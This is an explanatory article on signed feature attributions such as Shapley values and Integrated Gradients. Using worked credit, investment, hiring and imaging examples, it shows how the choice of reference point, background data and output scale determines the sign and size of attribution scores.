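# Signed feature attributions: how the reference point sets their sign and size, and how to read and plot them

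## What is a signed attribution, and what does zero stand for?

A predictive model is a function that turns a list of inputs, called features, into an output. A bank's model might take an applicant's income and number of late payments and return a credit rating. An image classifier takes pixel values and returns a probability for each kind of object. When the function is a deep network or a large set of decision trees, nobody can tell from its formula why one applicant got a particular result. Feature attribution methods help explain a single output by splitting it into one number, or score, per feature. A positive score means the feature raised the output, and a negative score means the feature lowered it.

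Whether an attribution is positive or negative depends on the point it is measured from. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, compare this to a car's speed, which has no meaning until something is chosen to count as stationary. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from the idea that blaming a cause means comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. But a model usually cannot run with a feature missing (an income field, for example, has to hold some number), so the method substitutes a value. The full set of substitute values is the reference, which many sources call the baseline. It may be an input of all zeros, the average case, or a sample of real cases known as background data.

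Most of these methods are additive, which Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, define by a single equation:

**output for the case = reference output + sum of the scores**

The reference output is the model's output at the reference, or its average output over the background data. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed that six existing methods have this additive form, and introduced SHAP, now a widely used family of methods and a software package.

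### A loan applicant and the average applicant

A toy credit model computes a rating as 2 × income − 3 × late payments, with income in tens of thousands. An applicant who earns 50,000 and has one late payment gets 10 − 3 = 7. The average applicant earns 60,000, has two late payments and gets 12 − 6 = 6. The attribution scores have to add up to the one-point difference between the two ratings.

For a linear model like this one, a feature's score is its weight times its difference from the reference:

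$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - r_i)$$

where $w_i$ is the weight, $x_i$ the applicant's value and $r_i$ the reference value.

| Feature | Weight | Applicant | Reference | Difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (tens of thousands) | 2 | 5 | 6 | −1 | −2 |
| Late payments | −3 | 1 | 2 | −1 | +3 |
| Output | | 7 | 6 | | sum: +1 |

Income has an attribution of −2, even though higher income raises the model's output, because this applicant earns less than average. Late payments lower the output, but this applicant's one late payment has an attribution of +3 because the average applicant has two. Neither the model's weights nor the applicant's record is enough on its own to determine these signs.

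Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, derive this rule for independent features with the mean as reference. Their reference output is the model's constant term plus each weight times its feature's mean, which is 6 in the toy model. Lundberg and Lee give the constant term alone as the reference output, which is 0 in the toy model. Adding the attributions to that gives 0 − 2 + 3 = 1 instead of the model's output of 7, so the version in Aas and colleagues is the one to use.

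*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that a linear model's attributions can also be the weights alone or each weight times its feature's value, depending on the starting assumptions. The weights alone (2 and −3) are the same for every applicant, so they describe the model as a whole. Weight times value gives +10 and −3, which sum to the full rating of 7. This is the same rule as before, but the reference is now an applicant with no income and no late payments, and that change reverses both signs.

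### Shapley values

In a nonlinear model, a feature has no single weight, because its effect may depend on the other features. The Shapley value, which comes from a 1953 paper by the game theorist Lloyd Shapley on dividing a joint payoff among players, accounts for this dependence. To compute it, we start with every feature at its reference value and switch the features one at a time to their values in the case. We credit each feature with the change in output when it is switched. We repeat this for every possible order, and a feature's Shapley value is the average of its credits.

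The loan applicant's two features can go in either order. If income goes first, the rating moves from 6 to 4, and late payments then raise it to 7. If late payments go first, the rating moves from 6 to 9, and income then lowers it to 7. Income gets −2 and late payments get +3 either way, because the order makes no difference in a linear model.

The order in which features are switched matters when they interact. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the model $x_1 x_2$ with case (1, 1) and reference (0, 0). Switching either feature from 0 to 1 first leaves the output at 0, and switching the other then raises it to 1. Each feature is switched second in one of the two orders, so its average contribution is ½.

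Written out for $M$ features, the average is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The sum runs over every set $S$ of features that leaves out feature $i$. The quantity $v(S)$ is the model's output when the features in $S$ have the case's values and the others are absent, so the bracket is the change in output from adding feature $i$ to $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ in a random ordering of the features. With three features, it is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set of one, and 1/3 for the set of two.

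The main difficulty is defining "absent". With one reference input, an absent feature takes the reference's value. With background data, there are two common ways to choose the value. The interventional method draws it from the background data regardless of the known features, while the conditional method draws it only from cases that match them. The two methods can differ only when the features are dependent.

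The amount of exact computation also grows quickly with the number of features. Twenty features have more than a million subsets, so software samples orders or uses the structure of particular kinds of model.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed a different route, for models with a slope (a gradient) that a computer can calculate. Instead of switching features one by one, Integrated Gradients moves all of them together, in a straight line from the reference $r$ to the case $x$:

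$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - r_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(r + \alpha(x-r)\big)\,d\alpha$$

The integral is the average slope of the output in feature $i$ along the line, where $\alpha$ is how far along the line a point lies. The score is again the feature's difference from the reference times a weight, but the weight is now this average slope. In the loan model the slope in income is 2 everywhere, so the score is −1 × 2 = −2, the same as before.

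The slope at the case itself is easier to compute than the average slope along the line from the reference, but it can miss a feature's effect. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a one-feature model whose output equals $x$ until $x$ reaches 1, then stays at 1. With 0 as the reference and 2 as the case, the output rises from 0 to 1, but the slope at 2 is zero, so a method that uses only that slope gives the feature a score of zero. Along the line from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying this by the difference of 2 between the case and the reference gives a score of 1, which matches the rise in output.

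With the same reference, the two methods' scores add up to the same total, but the methods can divide it differently among the features. Suppose a model returns the smaller of its two features, the reference is (0, 0) and the case is (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives the whole change of 1 to the first feature, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the reference to the case. Shapley values split the change evenly, because the output stays at 0 until both features have switched from their reference values to their case values. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed Integrated Gradients, still called it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result.

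### Completeness, and features the model never uses

Both methods satisfy completeness, which means the scores sum to the model's output minus the reference output. For Shapley values, the steps in any one order lead from the reference to the case, so the changes in output add up to the whole difference, and averaging over orders keeps that total. For Integrated Gradients, completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because adding up the slopes along a path gives the total change in output from one end to the other.

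Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, write that completeness "grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign of attributions". A score of +3 means that the feature's share of the change in output from the reference to the case is an increase of three units. Completeness can also be used to check the computation, which approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of points. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) recommends comparing the total of the scores with the difference in output. If the gap is large, the sum needs more points.

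Completeness alone is a weak requirement, though, because very different scores can have the same sum. For example, −2 and +3 sum to +1, and so do +100 and −99. Other rules have to narrow the choice. An important one, called the dummy property or Sensitivity(b), is that a feature scores zero if changing it never changes the output. If we add the applicant's shoe size to the loan data without changing the formula, switching the shoe size never changes the rating, and the slope in shoe size is zero along the whole line, so both methods give it a score of 0.

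One exception is that conditional Shapley values can give a nonzero attribution to a feature the model ignores. Merrick and Taly describe a toy hiring model for a moving company that recommends every man and no woman. A second feature records whether the applicant is a good lifter, and the model ignores it. In the background data, 90% of applicants are men, so the reference output is 0.9, and all the good lifters are men. For a man who lifts well, the output is 1. Interventional Shapley values give +0.10 to sex and 0 to lifting. Conditional ones give +0.05 to each, because knowing that an applicant lifts well implies that he is a man, which raises the expected output from 0.9 to 1. The conditional result is misleading for a reader who wants to know what the model uses, because it attributes half of the model's reliance on sex to lifting.

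### Three different zeros

Plots of signed scores have a zero line, and it is easy to read the wrong zero into it.

Whether a feature has the *value* 0 depends on its units and coding. Zero degrees Celsius, for example, is 32 degrees Fahrenheit. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) uses temperature to illustrate the sensible requirement that scores should stay the same when the model, the case and the reference are all converted from one scale to the other. A feature with a value of 0 can also have a large score. An applicant with no late payments would score −3 × (0 − 2) = +6 for that feature. Similarly, SHAP's tutorial on film reviews, *Sentiment Analysis with Logistic Regression*, notes that the absence of the word "bad" from a review can matter as much as the words that are there.

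In the linear model, a feature gets a *score* of 0 when its value equals the reference value. Someone who earns exactly 60,000 gets 0 for income, although income still has a weight of 2 and a raise would still lift the rating. So a score of 0 doesn't prove that the feature had no effect.

In the loan model, an applicant with an income of 30,000 and two late payments gets an *output*, or rating, of 0, which has no special meaning. An applicant whose scores sum to 0 has a rating of 6, the reference output. The zero line therefore stands for "no change from the reference", and it matches an output of 0 only if the reference output is 0. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to look for a reference whose output is close to 0, since the scores then split the output itself and the reader can ignore the reference. They considered a black image to be such a reference for image models, but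 when Cui and Fan fed one to DETR, a model that finds objects in pictures, it still returned boxes and class scores.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes a hypothetical patient whose blood sugar is 0, which would be fatal. A model correctly predicts a high risk. With an all-zeros reference, Integrated Gradients gives blood sugar a score of exactly 0, because the value does not differ from the reference. The value and the score are both 0, while the model's output is far from 0.

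### A sign belongs to one output

An attribution explains one number. If a classifier returns a probability for each of a thousand classes, someone has to choose which one to explain, and the signs of the scores depend on that choice. If the only two classes are acceptance and rejection, the probability of rejection is 1 minus the probability of acceptance, so each feature's score for rejection is its score for acceptance with the sign reversed.

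So "negative" does not mean "bad". In the loan example, a high rating is good for the applicant, so a positive attribution is too. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) uses a model that outputs the estimated log-odds of default, so a positive score is bad for the applicant because it raises their estimated risk relative to the reference. SHAP's film-review tutorial contradicts itself about the direction. It says that higher values make a review more likely to be negative, then in the next sentence says that the red features, which push the output up, raise the chance of a positive review. The second statement is correct, because the model's "True" class in the tutorial's code is the positive reviews.

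A positive attribution means that a feature pushed the output up, whether or not that favoured the correct answer. *TRACE* (2026) attributes models' yes-or-no answers about sound recordings, using the raw score for "yes" minus the raw score for "no" as the output, so a stretch of sound with a positive attribution pushed towards "yes". For questions about a sound that does occur in the recording, the net attribution on that sound was +0.420 when the models answered correctly and smaller but still positive, at +0.098, when they answered wrongly.

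The sign of a score can depend on the scale of the output as well as on the class. Many classifiers first compute a raw number for each class, the logit, and then convert the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) proves that a feature can raise a class's logit and still get a negative score for that class's probability. Suppose three classes start with equal logits, so each has a probability of one third. A feature then adds 1 to the logit of "cat", 2 to the logit of "dog" and nothing to the third. The probability of "cat" falls to about 24% even though its logit rose, because the logit of "dog" rose more.

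Even with only two classes, an attribution's sign can flip between the log-odds and probability scales. The log-odds of an event with probability $p$ is $\log(p/(1-p))$, which always rises when $p$ rises. Suppose a one-feature model has background data of two people, with log-odds of 0 and 4. Their average log-odds is 2. Their probabilities are 0.50 and 0.98, and the average of those is 0.74, which corresponds to log-odds of only 1.05. A person with log-odds of 1.5 has a probability of 0.82. The feature scores −0.5 on the log-odds scale, because this person is below the average log-odds, but +0.08 on the probability scale, because they are above the average probability.

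Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found the same kind of conflict with two independent, normally distributed features. When the average log-odds is positive, a person at the mean of both features gets a score of 0 for each feature on the log-odds scale but a positive score for each on the probability scale. The conflict comes from averaging over background data. If the reference is a single applicant and the log-odds is a linear function of the features, each feature moves the log-odds in only one direction. The probability moves the same way, so the two scales agree on every sign.

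## How does the choice of reference change the sign and size of a score?

### The sign-flip rule in a linear model

The loan applicant's income score went from −2 to +10, and their late-payments score went from +3 to −3, when the reference changed from the average applicant to the zero input (no income and no late payments).

A linear score is $w_i(x_i - r_i)$. The weight does not depend on the reference, so the score can change sign only if $x_i - r_i$ does, which happens exactly when the feature's value lies between the two references. The applicant's income of 5 lies between 0 and 6, and their one late payment lies between 0 and 2, so both scores change sign. An applicant with an income of 8 would score +16 against the zero input and +4 against the average applicant, so only the size of the score would change.

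Moving from reference $r$ to reference $r'$ adds $w_i(r_i - r'_i)$ to the score, regardless of the applicant's own value. Switching from the average applicant to the zero input therefore adds 12 to everybody's income score and subtracts 6 from everybody's late-payments score. The difference between two applicants' income scores stays the same whichever reference the bank uses. However, the ranking of features for one applicant can change. The late-payments score is larger in size when the reference is the average applicant (3 versus 2), while the income score is larger when it is the zero input (10 versus 3).

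### Do most signs flip between a zero and a mean reference?

In their 2026 survey of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey write that Integrated Gradients with a zero reference and with a mean reference can "disagree on the sign for most features". They cite *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, which contains no such result. That article applies Integrated Gradients to an image classifier and compares several references, including single-colour images, blurred images, random noise and samples of the training data, but not the mean image. Its maps show absolute values, which hide the signs, and it does not count sign disagreements.

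The claim could still be true of some datasets, and the sign-flip rule shows which. If a linear model's features are all positive, a zero reference and a mean reference give opposite signs for exactly the features where the case is below average. Incomes, prices and counts often include a few very large values that pull the mean up, so most cases fall below it, and most of a typical case's signs could flip. But analysts often standardise features first, by subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Every mean is then 0, so the two references are identical and no signs flip. The share of signs that flip therefore depends on the data and how analysts code them, so a general figure would mean little.

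### When features interact

In a linear model, each feature's score depends only on its own reference value. This stops being true when features interact. Take an investor whose profit is the number of shares they hold, $x_1$, times the change in the share price, $x_2$. To find the Shapley value of the shares, we switch them from $r_1$ to $x_1$ in both possible orders. If the shares go first, the price change is still at its reference value, and the profit moves by $(x_1 - r_1)\,r_2$. If the shares go second, the profit moves by $(x_1 - r_1)\,x_2$. The average of the two is

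$$\phi_1 = (x_1 - r_1)\,\frac{x_2 + r_2}{2}$$

Integrated Gradients gives the same formula because the slope of the profit in $x_1$ is $x_2$, which averages $(x_2 + r_2)/2$ along a straight line from the reference to the case.

Suppose the investor holds two shares and the price rises by 1, for a profit of 2. The table compares three references.

| Reference (shares, price change) | Reference output | Score for shares | Score for price change | Sum |
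|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| (1, −3) | −3 | −1 | +6 | 5 |
| (0, −3) | 0 | −2 | +4 | 2 |

The investor holds more shares than the reference in every row, but the score for shares is positive only in the first row. When the reference is (1, −3), the investor has one extra share. That share loses 3 at the reference price change and gains 1 at the actual one, so the score for shares is the average of −3 and +1, which is −1.

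The rows for (0, 0) and (0, −3) differ only in the reference for the *price change*, but the score for *shares* goes from +1 to −2. So a reader who checks only whether a feature is above or below its own reference can get the sign wrong. In the formula, the score for shares changes sign once $r_2$ falls below $-x_2$.

This cannot happen when raising a feature always raises the output, whatever values the other features have. Every step in the Shapley calculation for that feature then has the same sign as $x_i - r_i$, and so does its Integrated Gradients score. With a single reference input, the sign-flip rule therefore holds as it does for a linear model, although the size of the score still depends on the other features' references.

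In the product example from Sarpong and Commey, each feature of the case (1, 1) gets ½ against the reference (0, 0). Against (1, 0), the first feature gets 0 and the second gets 1, because only the second differs from its reference value. They regard both sets of scores as correct because each comes from a different comparison. They consider dependence on the reference a failure only if researchers don't state their reference, or if they present the scores as the only correct ones.

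### Averaging over many references

SHAP usually compares a case with a whole sample of background data, and this raises the question of what the reference then is. Merrick and Taly prove that an interventional Shapley value against a distribution equals the average of the Shapley values against its individual members:

$$\phi_i(\text{distribution}) = \text{average over members } r \text{ of } \phi_i(r)$$

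With background data, the quantity $v(S)$ in the Shapley formula is an average of model outputs, one for each member of the data. The formula multiplies these quantities by fixed numbers and adds them up, so averaging the outputs first gives the same scores as applying the formula to each member separately and averaging the results. Integrated Gradients allows the same averaging over references. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes a version, expected gradients, that repeatedly draws a random reference and a random point on the line from it to the input, then averages the results. Expected gradients needs more samples to converge than Integrated Gradients with one reference, because it averages over references as well as along the line.

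In a linear model, averaging the scores over the members of the background data gives the same result as comparing with the average member, which is why the loan example could use one average applicant. When features interact, the two methods can give different scores. Suppose the investor's background data contain just two people, at (0, 0) and (1, −3). The scores for shares are +1 and −1, which average to 0, and the scores for the price change are +1 and +6, which average to 3.5. The average member is at (0.5, −1.5), and comparing with that member gives −0.375 for shares and 3.125 for the price change. A report on scores therefore has to state whether the reference was the background data or their average.

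Merrick and Taly give a real example of what goes into such an average. Their model predicts whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year, and they examine a person with a lot of education for whom the model gives a surprisingly low output. They scored this person against members of the dataset one at a time, then used a clustering algorithm to group the members that led to similar scores. These are the scores for education:

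| Share of the background data | Average output of the group | This person's score for education |
|---|---|---|
| 55.3% | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| 28.0% | 0.31 | +0.08 |
| 10.2% | 0.67 | −0.15 |
| 4.4% | 0.99 | −0.06 |
| 2.1% | 0.67 | −0.47 |
| All | 0.24 | −0.01 |

The bottom row is the average of the other five, weighted by group size. The person's education raises the output relative to 28% of the dataset and lowers it relative to about 17%. The overall score of −0.01 depends on each group's share of the dataset, and would be positive in a sample with more people from the second group.

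The same study also drew every reference value evenly from the feature's full range, instead of from real people. This reweighting changed the score for education from −0.01 to +0.02 and the score for capital gains (profits from selling assets) from −0.03 to −0.79. This person had no capital gains, like over 90% of the people in the dataset, but almost every evenly drawn reference has some. The capital gains score fell because the person was now compared with people who had large capital gains, and the model gives such people very high outputs.

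### Interventional and conditional scores

The averaging result does not apply to conditional scores, because that method narrows the comparison group each time it conditions on another feature. In Merrick and Taly's hiring example, where the model recommends every man and ignores lifting, this narrowing gives lifting a nonzero score.

In their background data, 10% of applicants are women who are not good lifters, 40% are men who are not, and 50% are men who are. Take a man who lifts well, and switch lifting first:

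- **Conditional:** only good lifters stay in the comparison group. All of them are men, so the average output rises from 0.9 to 1, and lifting gets +0.1.
- **Interventional:** sex still comes from the whole background data, of whom 90% are men. The average output stays at 0.9, and lifting gets 0.

If sex comes first, the output reaches 1 immediately under both methods, so lifting gets no credit. Averaged over the two orders, lifting scores 0.05 under the conditional method and 0 under the interventional one.

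The background data also affect the sizes of interventional scores. Merrick and Taly show this with a second model, which recommends only men who lift well. The model treats its two features the same way, and this applicant is a man who lifts well, but sex gets an interventional score of 0.05 and lifting gets 0.45. Sex scores lower because 90% of the applicants in the background data are men, whereas only half of the applicants lift well. If the reference distribution contains all four combinations of the features equally often, each feature gets 0.375.

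The choice of method can also reverse a sign. For example, a model might compute a rating as the number of credit cards minus 3 × card debt, with both features measured in standard deviations from their means. If the features are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, people with many cards usually owe a lot. An applicant who is one standard deviation above the mean on both gets a rating of 1 − 3 = −2, compared with a reference output of 0.

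The linear rule gives interventional scores of +1 for cards and −3 for debt. The conditional score for cards is the average change in the expected rating when we learn about the cards, taken over both orders of learning the two features. If we learn about the cards first, the expected debt rises to 0.9, so the expected rating falls from 0 to 1 − 2.7 = −1.7. If we learn about the debt first, the expected number of cards rises to 0.9 and the expected rating is 0.9 − 3 = −2.1. Learning about the cards then raises it by 0.1, to −2. The average of −1.7 and +0.1 is −0.8, so cards have a conditional score of −0.8, compared with an interventional score of +1.

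Each score has the correct sign for what it measures. The interventional score reflects the fact that more cards raise the rating when debt is held fixed. But someone who knows only that an applicant has many cards should expect a lower rating, because people with many cards usually have more debt.

Interventional scores have a drawback, though, which is central to a dispute that Sarpong and Commey summarise. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue that conditional scores mistake association for causation, and recommend interventional scores for nearly all purposes. Aas and colleagues object that interventional scores rely on the model's output for combinations of features that never occur in the data. In the credit-card example, the method needs the model's rating for people with many cards and almost no debt. This does little harm with a linear model, because its formula is the same everywhere.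 But the training data for a neural network or a set of decision trees may have included no such people, and the model's outputs for them could be close to arbitrary. The stronger the correlation between features, the more an interventional score depends on such outputs.

A score labeled "SHAP" may be conditional or interventional. Merrick and Taly use the name for the conditional formula, following the definition in Lundberg and Lee's paper. But Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* that two of the most popular SHAP algorithms typically compute interventional scores: KernelSHAP, which works with any model, and TreeSHAP, which is for decision trees. TreeSHAP also has a setting that estimates conditional averages from how the training data divided among a tree's branches, according to Sarpong and Commey, so even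 the algorithm's name may not be enough to identify the kind of score.

Conditional scores are also harder to compute. Marzouk and colleagues compare the two methods when the background distribution is a finite dataset. For decision trees and linear regression, an algorithm can compute interventional scores in time that grows moderately with the size of the problem. Conditional scores for the same models are NP-hard to compute, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

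### When other people's data change

A person's scores can change even if nothing about that person changes, because the background data consist of other people. *VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with an artificial medical dataset. The dataset has two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and three groups of patients, with 1,000 in group A and 5,000 each in groups B and C. In the first version, the outcome is $X_1 + 0.2X_2$ for everybody. In the second version, the outcome for group C is $X_1 - 0.05X_1X_2$, while A and B keep the old formula.

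The researchers trained a neural network on each version and explained each network's output for a patient at the centre of group A, where the difference between the two formulas should not matter. In the first version, SHAP gave both features positive scores. In the second, the score for $X_1$ was larger and the score for $X_2$ was negative.

Gajewski and colleagues acknowledge that this could be an artefact of the neural networks. To check, they replaced the networks with programs that apply the true formulas directly. The scores were much the same, so a training error is an unlikely explanation. The patient's score uses the model's outputs for group C, as well as its outputs for mixed inputs that combine one of the patient's values with one from a member of group C. The experiment therefore shows that the sign of a person's score can depend on the model's outputs for people quite unlike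 them. But the outputs for group C change along with the background data, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of changing the background sample.

The researchers call this an "inherent flaw" in SHAP. It is a flaw if a reader wants to know how the model behaves near this patient, since that behaviour did not change. But a reader who wants to know why this patient's output differs from the average over all patients should see a different score, because that average includes group C.

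VARSHAP avoids distant data by varying the inputs slightly around the case and measuring how much less the output varies once a feature is fixed. In the VARSHAP paper's experiment, its scores stayed consistent between the two versions. The scores show how much a feature matters near the case, but not which way it pushed the output. For a linear model, a feature with weight $w_i$ gets a score of $-w_i^2$ times the variance of its small changes, so weights of 2 and −2 get the same score.

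### Signs that come from a small sample

Even after an analyst chooses a reference distribution, software often uses only a small sample from it. KernelSHAP's official implementation, for example, gives a warning if the sample has more than 100 members. The resulting scores are estimates, so they can have the wrong sign.

Since a score against a distribution is an average over members, the usual formula for the uncertainty of an average applies. Merrick and Taly use it to give a 95% confidence interval:

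$$\text{average score} \pm 1.96 \times \frac{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}{\sqrt{\text{number of references}}}$$

One test used a model that predicts hourly bike rentals, for an hour in which it predicted 210. With 100 random references, the hour of day scored −10, with a confidence interval from −36 to 15. With the full test set as references, the score was about +3 and the interval ran from 0.0 to 5.1, so the first score had the wrong sign. The first interval is so wide because the score for hour of day varies greatly from one reference to another, in both directions. Making the interval ten times narrower, as the full test set did, takes about a hundred times as many references.

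Checking completeness cannot detect this error, because scores from 100 references add up exactly to the model's output minus its average output on those references, however unusual they are. The confidence interval reveals the error, and computing it takes no further model runs if the software has kept the score against each reference.

If an analyst uses one background sample for every case in a linear model, the rule for sizes implies that an unrepresentative sample shifts everybody's score for a feature by the same amount. Suppose incomes in the loan example have a standard deviation of 30,000. The average of 100 randomly chosen applicants will usually fall within about 6,000 of the true average. Anybody whose income is that close to the true average could therefore get a positive or a negative score for income, depending on the sample. A plot of the scores would still look orderly, because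 all the points would have moved together.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much scores change when only the explanation is rerun. For the same model and case, they drew five different background samples of 100 rows each. The largest effect was on a large credit dataset with a neural network designed for tabular data. There, the feature with the largest score differed in 42.9% of comparisons between pairs of runs for the same borrower. Choosing the background rows more carefully reduced this to 32.0%. On two smaller datasets, one about credit and one about diabetes, the feature that usually ranked first did so in about 96–97% of runs.

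These are changes in the order of features by size. Hwang and colleagues do not count changes of sign, but their measurements of size give a rough idea of which signs might change. On the large credit dataset, where the model's output is a probability, scores from 100 random rows differed from scores based on the full training data by only 0.006 to 0.010 on average, taking all features together. A score of +0.05 is unlikely to become negative through an error of that size, but a score of +0.003 easily could. The order changed so often because many scores were close together, so small errors were enough to swap them.

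The study also tested a popular way to make reruns agree: replacing the background data with a few cluster centres. The runs agreed much better, but on the large credit dataset, scores computed with cluster centres were roughly three to eight times as far from the full-training-data scores as scores computed with random rows. A few cluster centres are a different reference from the data they summarise, so the scores can be stable and still be measured against a reference other than the intended one. Stable signs across reruns are evidence against sampling error only if every run estimates scores for the intended reference.

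### Signs that change when the model is retrained

Scores can vary with the training run as well as with the background sample. Training often involves random choices, such as a neural network's starting weights, so two runs on the same data can produce equally accurate models that use the features differently. A larger background sample doesn't remove this variation, because the scores may describe each model correctly. Hwang and colleagues found that retraining generally caused more disagreement than rerunning the explanation on the smaller datasets, and less on the larger ones.

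*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports a test in which 50 models were trained on the same data with different random seeds and explained on the same test cases. The order of importance was unstable across models for 23% of feature pairs, and for 37% when the split between training and test data also varied. Most of the instability therefore came from training. Like the results of Hwang and colleagues, these figures concern the order of features and do not show whether any signs changed.

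*Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (Bensmail, 2026) reports scores with reversed signs for models that use the activity of 1,000 genes to distinguish tumours from normal tissue. When Bensmail retrained a deep neural network with different seeds, the scores from most of the networks pointed in one direction, while those from a minority pointed the opposite way. Boosted decision trees, also retrained with different seeds, all gave the same explanation. All the scores used the same background reference and the same patients within each split of the data, so a change of reference cannot explain the reversal.

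The networks may still agree about the biology when a gene's score changes sign between them, because the scores explain the logit for one class, and a logit can move without any change in the probabilities. Suppose a gene raises one network's "tumour" logit by 2 and leaves its "normal" logit alone. In another network, the same gene lowers the "tumour" logit by 1 and the "normal" logit by 3. The gap between the logits grows by 2 in both networks, so the gene has the same effect on the probability of a tumour, but its scores for the "tumour" logit are +2 and −1. Bensmail notes that scores for the logit and scores for the probability can have opposite signs for this network. If the scores explained the difference between the two logits instead, a sign that still reversed would mean that the networks do use the gene in opposite ways.

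## Can any reference be neutral?

Changing the reference can reverse a score's sign, so researchers have looked for one that favours no particular comparison. Some candidates look blank, such as a black image or a row of zeros. Others look like ordinary inputs but lead the model to an uninformative output. Some researchers doubt that any reference is neutral, and think the reader should pick one to suit their question.

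### The zero input

A zero input needs no background data, so a person's scores do not depend on who else is in the dataset. It works best when 0 means that something is absent, as in a word count, where 0 means that the word does not appear in the text. *OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) explains models of physical systems, and in its model of how heat spreads, 0 means that a region has no heat.

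But with a reference of 0, every feature whose value is 0 scores 0, as the patient's fatal blood sugar did. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows the same problem in photographs. With a black image as the reference, Integrated Gradients cannot highlight the black parts of a killer whale, even if the classifier relies on them. With a reference of another colour, it misses pixels of that colour instead.

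In many datasets, 0 does not mean "absent". *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a category coded as 0, 1, 2 or 3. If 0 stands for "north" in a list of regions, a zero reference compares every applicant with a northerner, and region always gets an attribution of 0 for northerners. *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients* (Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues, 2024) describes similar problems in particle physics. An angle of 0 is a specific direction, some features may be unable to take the value 0, and an input of all zeros generally does not represent a physical object.

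A reference value of 0 can also change how the modelled system behaves. Stiller and colleagues explain a model of fluid flowing through a porous material. The model's input is the permeability of each patch (how easily fluid passes through it), and a patch with a permeability of 0 is impassable. With a zero reference, the large scores therefore cluster around the point whose output the researchers are explaining, because those patches control whether any fluid reaches it. When absent patches take the sample's average permeability instead, fluid can always flow, and the scores spread over the whole field. The median correlation between the two sets of scores was −0.24. It was −0.02 in a second model, of a substance that diffuses and sticks to its surroundings.

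The words "zero reference" can also describe an average case, because standardising a feature moves its mean to 0. For a feature with mean $m_i$ and standard deviation $s_i$, a linear model's weight has to change from $w_i$ to $w_i s_i$ to give the same outputs as before. With a reference of 0, the score is then

$$w_i s_i \times \frac{x_i - m_i}{s_i} = w_i\,(x_i - m_i)$$

which is the score against the average case. A row of zeros in standardised loan data is therefore the average applicant, while in the raw data it is someone with no income and no late payments. A chart labelled "zero baseline" is therefore ambiguous unless the reader knows how the analyst prepared the data.

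Some datasets mix the two meanings. Haug and colleagues standardised their continuous features but coded categories as whole numbers. A row of zeros in such data describes somebody who is average on the continuous features and belongs to whichever categories are coded 0.

### Blurred, random and most-distant images

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compares several reference images that might avoid the problem of a single blank colour. One is the valid image farthest from the original, which sets every pixel to whichever end of the brightness range is farther away. On a scale from 0 to 1, each pixel therefore differs from the original by at least 0.5. According to the article, this image contains a lot of information about the original, much as a photographic negative does, so it does not represent missing information.

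The most-distant image is also a poor choice for signed scores. A pixel with a brightness of 0.49 has a reference of 1, while one with a brightness of 0.51 has a reference of 0. In a linear model that gives both pixels a weight of 1, the first scores −0.51 and the second +0.51, although they look almost identical.

Using a blurred copy of the image as the reference matches people's intuition about missing detail, but it makes each pixel's reference an average of its neighbourhood. A pixel in the middle of an even patch of colour hardly differs from that average, so it gets a small score, and the largest scores tend to fall on edges and fine texture.

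Random noise has no preferred colour, but some pixels will happen to match their reference and score close to 0. Averaging over many random images removes these accidents. The article also tries noise centred on the original image, which causes trouble for signed scores. Each reference value is as likely to be above the pixel's own value as below it, so in a linear model the positive and negative scores cancel, and every pixel's average score is 0. (Pixels near the limits of the brightness range are an exception, because the noise cannot go equally far in both directions.)

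Expected gradients uses real training images as references instead of noise. No single colour then scores 0 in every comparison, but the article points out that the analyst still has to choose a distribution. A blind spot can also remain because, in a linear model, a feature at its average value still scores 0.

Bardhan and colleagues used simulated particle collisions to test averages over data. Their classifier separates collisions that produce a hypothetical heavy quark from ten kinds of ordinary collision, called background events. They scored the features of 5,000 quark events against an input of all zeros and against about 200 background events, then ranked the features by each set of scores. They trained new classifiers on only the top features from each ranking. With up to about 15 features, the classifiers were more accurate when the ranking was based on background events.

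The background events also suit the physicists, who want to know what distinguishes a new particle from known processes. But the test shows which features are useful for training a new classifier, and the original classifier may have used other features that carry the same information.

### Values drawn evenly from each feature's range

Another approach is to draw each reference value uniformly from the feature's full range. The scores then do not depend on how common each value is, which is why sex and lifting got equal scores in the second hiring model.

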